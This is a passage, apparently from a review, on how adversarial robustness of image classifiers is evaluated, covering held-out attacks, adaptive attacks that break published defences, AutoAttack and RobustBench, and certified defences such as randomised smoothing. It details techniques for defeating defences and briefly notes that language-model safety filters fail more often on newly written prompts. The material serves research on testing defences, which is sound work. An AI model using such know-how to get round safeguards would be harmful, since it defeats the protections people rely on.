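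The practical use is a training method that adds a penalty proportional to V(h, S). On CIFAR-10, with L∞ attacks of up to 8/255 as the source, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against the source and four other threat models together from 2.5% to 12.6%. The four others were larger L∞ changes, L2 changes, small shifts of pixels, and recolouring. Accuracy on the source attack rose only from 47.5% to 48.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. With an L2 source, the combined figure rose from 0.3% to 11.8% and clean accuracy fell by only about three points. These results seem to support the theory, but the defence is still weak, since it fails on about seven pictures in eight against the combined attacks.

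### Training against changes people cannot see

Another approach is to train against a set of alterations so broad that few attacks fall outside it. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained networks against any change that a person would probably not notice. They approximated human judgement with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two pictures produce in a neural network. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), repeatedly searches for a damaging picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original and trains on it.

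They then tested PAT on L∞, L2, pixel-shifting and recolouring attacks, none of which it had used. On CIFAR-10, the best version labelled 27.8% of pictures correctly under all four, compared with 1.0% for a network trained on L∞ attacks and 4.0% for one trained on L2 attacks. The best network trained directly on all four reached 21.4%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a JPEG attack added, PAT reached 32.5% and L2 training 12.3%. But PAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.6%, about 15 points below that of the network trained on L∞ attacks.

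Dai and colleagues object to reading these results as generalisation, because the perceptual attack was the strongest in the comparison and its perturbation set contains a large part of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues' own data support this objection. Nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or pixel-shifting attack was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, so PAT had already trained against most of what the left-out attacks could do. Against the full version of the perceptual attack, the kind it had trained on, PAT's accuracy was only 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.4% on the ImageNet subset, far below its accuracy against the attacks it had not seen.

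PAT is still a sensible defence if its training set covers what attackers will try. But an attack that is new to the defender can be easy to stop, and a high score against such an attack is weak evidence of how the defence would handle a hard one.

### Matching the strength of attacks

Calibrating attacks before comparing them is part of the answer, and one way to do this is to test how noticeable their changes are to people. Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers an original picture and an altered one for a second each, with a short blank between, and asked whether the two were the same. They used about 14,000 answers to set small, medium and large limits for each attack, so that at each size people noticed the changes about equally often across attacks. The ImageNet tests used the medium limits, but the CIFAR-10 tests kept limits from earlier papers, so the attacks in those tests may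 not be equally strong.

Kaufmann and colleagues used human raters for a different purpose, to check that their attacks were not unfairly strong. Raters chose the right label for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of altered ones, so most of the altered pictures were still recognisable. The exception was "glitch", which shifts coloured bars sideways. Raters labelled only 80.2% of those pictures correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. This check limits how strong an attack can be, but attacks within that limit can still differ in strength.

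Dai and colleagues address the problem in their scoring. They count an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under both the source attack and the left-out attack, so a weak left-out attack can't raise the score above accuracy on the source attack.

Each defence can also be compared with a specialist, a network trained on the left-out attack, as in UAR. Suppose a defence keeps 60% accuracy under that attack. If the specialist keeps 62%, the defence has done very well, with a ratio of 97%. If the specialist keeps 95%, the attack was easy to defend against, and the ratio is only 63%. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) scored 16 defences this way on CIFAR-10, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. No defence had trained on more than a small share of these 180 combinations.

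The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30, so even the defence that achieved it kept at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Warping and pixel-shifting attacks did the most damage on average. Extra training data raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because of the warping attack.

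The specialist is only a rough benchmark, because Dai and colleagues used small ResNet-18 networks to save computing time and because a specialist need not be the best possible defence. PAT, for instance, resisted the pixel-shifting attack better than a network trained on it, by 64.5% to 53.9%.

A more serious limit is that calibration accounts for how much an attack may change a picture, but not for how well it searches for a harmful change. Poor search probably inflated the results for DINOv2, the top scorer in Kaufmann and colleagues' table. Quadrupling the L∞ limit from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered its accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, which suggests that the search was failing. When the team switched to two attacks from the AutoAttack battery, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit. The same switch lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks by only about five points at 4/255.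 All eight attacks used to compute DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% rely on the same basic search that failed, so that figure may also be too high.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has kept the idea of testing on unseen alterations, sometimes with better searches. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of alteration on six datasets to find out which design choices help against those absent from training. It generates its L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with AutoAttack, which should avoid the DINOv2 problem. (An L1 limit caps the plain sum of the changes.)

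Some recent scores are much higher than the older ones. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a purification defence, which tries to clean a picture before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 it reports 65.11% accuracy under unseen L1 attacks and 73.57% under unseen L2 attacks with a limit of 1. At the same L2 limit, Laidlaw and colleagues had measured 47.8% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 33.3% for their best version of PAT. The comparison is loose because purification can make the attacker's gradient search harder, so the new figure depends heavily on how well the attack handles the cleaning step.

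Detection is an easier task, since a detector only has to decide whether someone has altered a picture. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was trained on two attacks and reached 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four others, compared with about 50% for guessing. One rival detector came close, with 89.5% to 94.5%. When the altered pictures came from attacks on a different network, however, the new detector still reached 87% to 95%, while the rival dropped to between 73.5% and 77%. The gap between the two detectors was much larger when the attacked network changed than when the attack method changed.

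Filters that screen requests to language models have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every filter tested did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

### Four attacks in training, 264 in the test

The most favourable result for this view comes from Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*. They consider an attacker who can only make transfer attacks from public models. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights, can't train a model, and can't send the target long series of test images. All changes to the images stay within an L∞ limit. Pairing 24 public models with 11 attack methods gives 264 possible attacks.

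They began with a payoff matrix like Mahmood and colleagues', with four transfer attacks and four networks, each trained on one of the attacks. The best mixture of the four networks had an expected accuracy of 73.0%, while a single network trained on all four attacks had an accuracy of at least 90.4% under each.

PubDef, the resulting defence, trains on one attack method applied to three or four public models. Sitawarin and colleagues pick the models from groups trained in different ways: normally, on L∞ attacks, on L2 attacks (for CIFAR-10 only), or on common corruptions such as noise and blur. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

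| Dataset | Attacks used in training | All 264 attacks | Best earlier adversarially trained network, all 264 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.6% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

Accuracy drops by less than two points from known to unknown attacks on the CIFAR datasets. That is impressive, because the minimum accuracy over 264 attacks would tend to be lower than the minimum over four even if the unknown attacks were no harder. PubDef also loses little accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 96.3% for an undefended network.

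The 260 new attacks may not differ much from those used in training, though. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the 264 attacks are more alike than researchers had expected, and their other experiments support this. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy by only about one point. Leaving out the model trained on L2 attacks lowered accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the one trained on corruptions lowered it by 31.7. Accuracy depended on whether training had covered each group of source models, so the number of unseen attacks is a poor guide to how demanding the test was.

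PubDef also loses its robustness when attackers can do more than it assumes. An attacker who can query the model 1,000 times per image cuts its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, although adding random noise to the inputs restores most of the lost accuracy. An attacker who has the weights can reduce accuracy to 0% with ordinary gradient steps. Sitawarin and colleagues say the defence suits only owners who can keep their weights secret. None of the 264 attacks used PubDef's own weights, so adding more attacks of the same kind would not have exposed this weakness.

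## The view that only attacks designed for the defence count

PubDef's collapse against an attacker who had its weights would not surprise researchers who specialise in breaking defences. They treat accuracy under ready-made attacks as a sanity check at best, even when the builders left those attacks out of tuning. They judge a defence by how well it withstands an attack designed for it by someone who has studied it.

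### How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. It exceeds worst-case accuracy by the share of images for which a harmful alteration exists but the attacks failed to find it. A builder can raise accuracy under attack either by removing harmful alterations or by making them harder to find. Only removing them also raises worst-case accuracy, and the test result does not show which the builder has done.

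It is easy to make alterations harder to find by accident. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities p with exponentials. Most attacks try to increase the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summing over the wrong classes i.

Multiplying every score by a large constant doesn't change which score is highest, so every label and the worst-case accuracy stay the same. But if the correct class then leads by 200, each wrong class has a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero and p_y to one, so the gradient becomes zero and gives the attack no direction to move in.

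In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report results for a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues stated an informal theorem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for any attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust. Holding an attack out of tuning does little to solve this problem, because a held-out attack that follows the same useless gradient as the attacks used in tuning will fail for the same reason.

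*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and has to respect only the agreed limits. If the defender changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and a new one is needed. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to a final check on test data.

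By this definition, none of the 64 attacks in Mahmood and colleagues' payoff matrix is adaptive to the finished ensemble, because all of them existed before the program computed the weights. Some were designed for parts of the ensemble, such as MAGE-D for the detector. Adding a new attack to the matrix and solving the program again produces a new defence, which nobody has yet attacked.

### Combining weak defences

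*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. It distinguished a static attacker, who uses existing methods and is unaware of the defence, from an adaptive one, and tested three combined defences against the adaptive attacker.

One of these, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones when the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

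Warren He and colleagues included the squeezing in the attacker's search. On CIFAR-10 they fooled the colour-reduced classifier on every picture they tried, with an average L2 change of 0.945, compared with 0.214 for an undefended classifier. Smoothing gave no protection, with an average change of 0.205. The combined detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. They also joined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and could fool all three with only slightly more change than the strongest required alone. One likely reason is that pictures made to evade one detector often evaded others.

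Colour reduction gave some protection, since it forced the attacker to make changes more than four times as large, but He and colleagues judged the larger changes still imperceptible. They used only 100 test pictures from each dataset. They also measured the size of change an attacker needed rather than accuracy at a fixed limit, so the experiments don't give an accuracy figure for any of the three. The experiments are still good evidence that combining defences need not help much.

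### Thirteen published defences

Designers responded to this criticism by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with some adaptive attacks, and found attacks that defeated all thirteen. The designers of twelve replied, and all confirmed the results.

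The damage varied, with one network falling from 50% accuracy to 0.16%. Another defence, which blends each picture with others and averages the predictions, fell from 57% to 43.9%, about the accuracy of its adversarially trained network without blending. The team had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. It does show that builders are poor judges of their own work. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

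Three of the thirteen were ensembles. One is based on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even if some of its digits have flipped. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each network in the ensemble learns to predict one digit. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted digits. Because each network has a different task, an alteration that fools a few of them should still leave the right codeword nearest. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031.

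They also reported nearly 40% accuracy with a limit of 0.5, which is impossible for a worst-case figure. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. The ensemble must give that grey picture a single label, which is right for only one class in ten, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The designers had instead taken the curve's decline as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

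*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) traces the likely cause to the code, which squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. The squashing function is nearly flat when a network is confident, and logarithms are unstable near zero, so little of the gradient remained and the original attacks were optimizing a badly distorted function.

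To repair the search, the team removed the squashing and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one. Accuracy dropped below 20%. It fell below 5% when they then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points each, and counted an attempt as successful if it worked at any step.

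Another ensemble was trained so that its members would make diverse predictions. Its designers tested it with many attacks, but several were close variants of one another and took only ten small steps. With the perturbation limited to 0.01, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original, cut it to 0%. If the designers had tuned on some of their original attacks and held out another of the same family, the held-out accuracy would probably have agreed with the rest and also been too high.

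The last ensemble, a vote among three networks with different numerical precision, kept 1.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Its designers had reported 13.5% at a limit more than three times as large.

Few defences have survived adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up, as do some defences that come with proofs. Language-model safeguards also need adaptive testing, because a safeguard that stops a fixed set of known attacks may not stop an attacker who keeps adjusting to it.

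### A standard test: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Experts can't study every new defence by hand. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum that every defence should pass, with no settings for the user to adjust. It runs four attacks and scores the classifier by the strongest attack per image:

- APGD, the repeated gradient attack from Mahmood and colleagues' payoff matrix, with the cross-entropy as its loss.
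- APGD with a loss that rescaling cannot distort. In its basic form, this is −(z_y − z_r)/(z_1 − z_3), where z_r is the highest wrong score and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the top and bottom equally.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches by trying random changes.

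The variety of attacks matters because each one fails badly on some network. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the other loss reduced it to 0%. On another, FAB did not lower accuracy at all, while Square Attack cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one model, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that needed much more computation. An automatic test could therefore find many of the errors that adaptive attackers had been finding by hand.

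In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They exclude three kinds of classifier on which standard attacks tend to fail: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. The software also warns if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, because this should happen only if something is wrong with the gradients. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard shows the resulting accuracy as "best known".

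In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a Wide ResNet published in 2024 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. They had trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04% accuracy under attack on the same RobustBench list. The highest-placed ensemble, MixedNUTS, was sixth, with 69.71% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 95.19%, higher than any entry above it.

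The leaderboard also records what AutoAttack misses. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations from the values inside a trained network. It has three entries, each built on a network that is also on the list. To adapt the attack, the attacker replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
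|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the MeanSparse add-on seems to help every time. Under the adapted attack, each network does slightly worse with it than without it. The errors are only two or three points, but they are enough to reverse the conclusion. Judged by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would have topped both lists.

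Larger misses also occur. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied and had only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject altered images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the work of fitting an attack to a defence, though they wrote this before AI systems could design attacks.

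### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported results that would have led the field. Without adversarial training, their defence kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list was still below 43% in April 2026.

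The defence uses a single network to classify noisy copies of each picture together, at four resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. The copies also have small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. Simple classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers also give predictions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the predictions from earlier layers are still mostly dog.

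They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which addresses the weakness of averaging. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. It then takes the median score for each class across the predictors. When the predictors are layers of one network, it instead takes a score of fixed rank, such as the third highest.

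In the earlier example of the altered cat picture, one thoroughly fooled classifier made the average come out as "dog". If the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, the first subtraction leaves "cat" with 0, 0 and −2.94, and "dog" with −0.41, −0.20 and 0. The second subtraction changes nothing because each class already has a highest score of 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −0.20 for "dog", so CrossMax correctly picks "cat".

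Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had an argument that did not depend on AutoAttack. When they altered images to push the defence towards a class, people could recognise that class in the results, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the network relied on features people would recognise.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and got a CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack about ten points below the reported 72%. The reported figure came from larger models, trained for longer, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. Zhang and colleagues then plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface. When they froze the random choices, the surface became much smoother, but it still had a dip where a gradient search could get stuck.

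CrossMax was the other obstacle because it takes a median, which depends on one predictor at a time. That predictor changes as the attacker alters the picture, so the gradient keeps switching direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed their attack on a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead, then tested the resulting pictures on the real defence. The table shows the accuracy left after each improvement to the attack.

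| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With each gradient averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similarly adapted APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

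Even the plain gradient attack beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps evened out some of the randomness. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from avoiding CrossMax, which shows that much of the apparent robustness came from the difficulty of searching for attacks through that rule. None of the techniques was new. The defence's designers had also relied on AutoAttack to test a classifier that makes random choices, a kind that the RobustBench leaderboard's rules exclude.

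The recognisable attack pictures were weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks often produce them, but this defence also produced them despite having little robustness.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented the bug in the first version of the re-evaluation and maintained that the defence has "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that stay within the limit. The corrected figures are compatible with this claim, since an undefended network's accuracy would be about 0%. But 11% is far below the 44% of the 2018 network on RobustBench, and even further from the accuracy first reported. Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions with adversarial training, which may well be stronger.

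### Testing the attack instead of the defence

When an attack finds nothing, either the defence is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to tell whether the attack is at fault. Their binarisation test plants an error in the classifier and checks whether the attack can find it. For each test picture, it works as follows:

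1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, so that anything inside it that hinders attacks stays in place.
2. Make some random alterations well within the permitted limit, and others exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to label the first group, along with the original picture, "0" and the second group "1". If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. A permitted alteration that changes the label from "0" to "1" certainly exists, so a good attack should find one.

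The attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The team also tries about as many random alterations as the attack uses, because a high score means little if the test is so easy that random alterations do nearly as well.

They applied the test to thirteen defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. All thirteen had much lower accuracy than first reported. The original evaluations of eleven failed the test, including that of the error-correcting ensemble, for which the team trained a matching ensemble of new last layers. Two of the defences had not been broken before. For one, the original attack scored 0.04, and the team found that part of the network had kept adjusting itself during the attack. After they fixed this and ran the attack for more steps, it scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.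 The other defence used a detector, which the original attack had not targeted. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test also flagged "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Zhang and colleagues found that the original attack passed the test on only 60% of images, so the defence's designers could have discovered the problem without inventing a better attack.

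Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Two flawed evaluations passed. One was of the voting ensemble with mixed precision. Its designers' attack worked properly, but they had set it to move away from the label the ensemble predicted instead of the correct label, so when the ensemble had already misclassified a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this because its modified classifier always starts with the right label. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing, though, shows only that the evaluation is unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to an error in a proof, which doesn't make the theorem false.

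Someone could apply the test to a tuned ensemble by planting errors in it and seeing whether the listed attacks find them. This provides a check that held-out attacks do not, and it doesn't require inventing an attack that isn't on the list.

### The case for keeping a fixed suite

Defenders of standard tests reply that the strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it. If the attack fails, readers can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attacker missed a better attack. The thirteen defences support this reply as much as the critics' view, since the designers of most of them had already run their own adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein add that even papers that try to follow the published guidelines can get the evaluation badly wrong. The bug in the first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" shows that errors can also make a defence look worse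 than it is.

Designing an attack for a particular defence also takes expert effort. An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied on outsiders to attack them, but Croce and colleagues report that outsiders did not submit attacks often enough to keep it useful. AutoAttack needs no expert, and the leaderboard's team can run it independently of a defence's designers.

Testing every method with the same attacks also makes small differences measurable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a new fast training method scores 50.45% under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best earlier one. If each method had faced an attack designed for it, a gap that small could reflect how hard each attacker had tried. The paper also reports that the rest of AutoAttack succeeded on no input that the two APGD attacks had missed, and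 describes this as consistent with no gradient masking. That interpretation is reasonable for an ordinary adversarially trained network, especially since one of the remaining attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

In practice, the two camps now disagree less than they did. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls AutoAttack the test that researchers widely consider most reliable, while RobustBench's documentation describes it and adaptive attacks as complementary. Tramèr and colleagues still want builders to run standard attacks, but as a first step. For most top entries on the CIFAR-10 list, no known attack beats AutoAttack by as much as half a point, although for some this may only mean that nobody has tried hard to find a better one.

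That record comes from deterministic classifiers that always output a class. In Mahmood and colleagues' best ensembles, members are selected at random and the output can be "adversarial" instead of a class, so the leaderboard's rules exclude these ensembles and AutoAttack cannot test them without modification. The argument for a fixed suite is therefore weakest for such ensembles.

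## The view that only a proof covers every attack

Even when a skilled researcher's adaptive attack fails, a better one may exist. Some researchers therefore conclude that only a proof can establish how robust a defence is, because a proof covers the whole perturbation set, including images that no attack has reached. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Thinking* that tests on known cases give no information about untested perturbations. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers present such proofs in *Position*, but they agree that most defences without proofs counter only particular attacks, and that an attacker needs just one that the defender missed.

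The r* of a tuned ensemble covers only the attacks on its list. Certified accuracy is based on proofs for the whole perturbation set, so if the proofs are sound, no new attack inside that set can lower it.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any image to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

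### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get a proof. It takes any base classifier f and builds a new classifier that returns the label f gives most often when random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. The new classifier works like a voting ensemble, except that the votes come from f labelling many noisy copies of the picture instead of from different members.

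In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certify a picture as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through f and take the commonest label as a guess.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies through f and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a number p that is almost certainly no higher than the label's true probability. The chance of setting it too high is at most 0.1%.
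4. If p is above ½, report that the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). The radius grows with the noise and with the share of copies that agree, but the number of copies limits how large it can be.

The proof rests on the fact that altering a picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the label cannot lose much of its support. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that give the label with probability p, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the label's probability after the move is

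Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier does at least as well. The argument uses nothing about f except p, so it applies to networks of any size or design. It is also the best possible on that information, since for any longer alteration there is some base classifier with the same p that it would defeat.

If σ is 0.5 and f labels about 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a cat picture as "cat", then p is 0.9 after allowing for sampling error. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An alteration of length 0.3 could lower the probability of "cat" to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

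This is an L2 radius, but the usual CIFAR-10 limit is L∞. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, far outside the certified 0.64. To cover the usual limit with the same noise, f would have to label more than 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly. More noise allows a larger radius but hides details the classifier uses. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 44%.

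### Proofs about the network itself

Other methods analyse the network's arithmetic without sampling. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes the range of possible outputs of each layer in turn. If the correct class's lowest possible final score is higher than every other class's highest, no permitted alteration can change the label.

The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose a pixel value x can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and part of the network computes x − x. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up with each layer, and after enough of them the final ranges overlap even for a safe picture.

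A complete verifier removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each case fixes which of the two every unit does, which makes the network linear and the bounds exact. But k undetermined units can require up to 2^k cases, and Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of these networks is NP-complete. In practice, verifiers combine bounds that are quick to compute with as much splitting as the time limit allows.

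One can also design a network to make the proof easy. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier's scores have a known L, measured in L2 distance, and the top score leads the next by a margin M, the label cannot change within a radius of M/(L√2). Finding M takes only one pass through the network. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 labelled a CIFAR-10 picture with a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to eliminate that margin. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same picture, which implies a margin of only about 0.34.

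### Certifying an ensemble

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extended such proofs to ensembles. It used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. The attacker knows every member's weights and how the ensemble combines its members, but must fool the whole ensemble with a single altered picture.

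What counts as fooling an ensemble depends on how it combines its members' outputs. An averaging ensemble is jointly robust on a picture if no permitted alteration gives a wrong class the highest average score. A unanimous ensemble, which answers only when all members agree, is jointly robust if no permitted alteration makes every member give the same wrong label. A refusal therefore counts as a success for the defender, as with Mahmood and colleagues' detector.

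Jonas and Evans gave the members different strengths by training each to resist attacks on only some of the digits. In the ensemble of ten, each member specialised in a single digit. The member for the digit 3, for example, had a certified accuracy of 84.2% on pictures of 3s but 8.5% on the whole test set.

| Ensemble on MNIST, L∞ limit 0.1 | Certified | Errors on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
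| Two networks, averaged | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five networks, averaged | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten networks, averaged | 85.6% | 1.5% |
| Ten networks, unanimous | 85.4% | 0.1%, with 9.7% refused |

Nearly all of the gain came with the first five networks. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensembles, because each member was as large as the single network, so an ensemble of ten had ten times as many weights. The choice of specialities also mattered a great deal. When Jonas and Evans trained two networks to resist being pushed towards particular digits, instead of protecting particular digits from attack, they could certify only 35.6% of the pictures.

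They certified an average by treating the members as one large network with a final layer that averages the scores. A proof for the average also covers the unanimous ensemble. If the correct class has the highest average score on every altered version of a picture, then for each version and each wrong class, at least one member scores the correct class higher, so the members can never all agree on a wrong class.

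Majority voting was much harder to certify. Jonas and Evans checked each member separately and required proofs for more than half of them. With five members that each protected two digits, hardly any picture had the three proofs it needed, so certified accuracy was close to zero. The ensemble may still have been robust, because an attacker would have had to fool three members with the same alteration, and checking members separately doesn't show whether that was possible. A complete verifier could have settled the question, but the one they tried became too slow on networks large enough to be useful.

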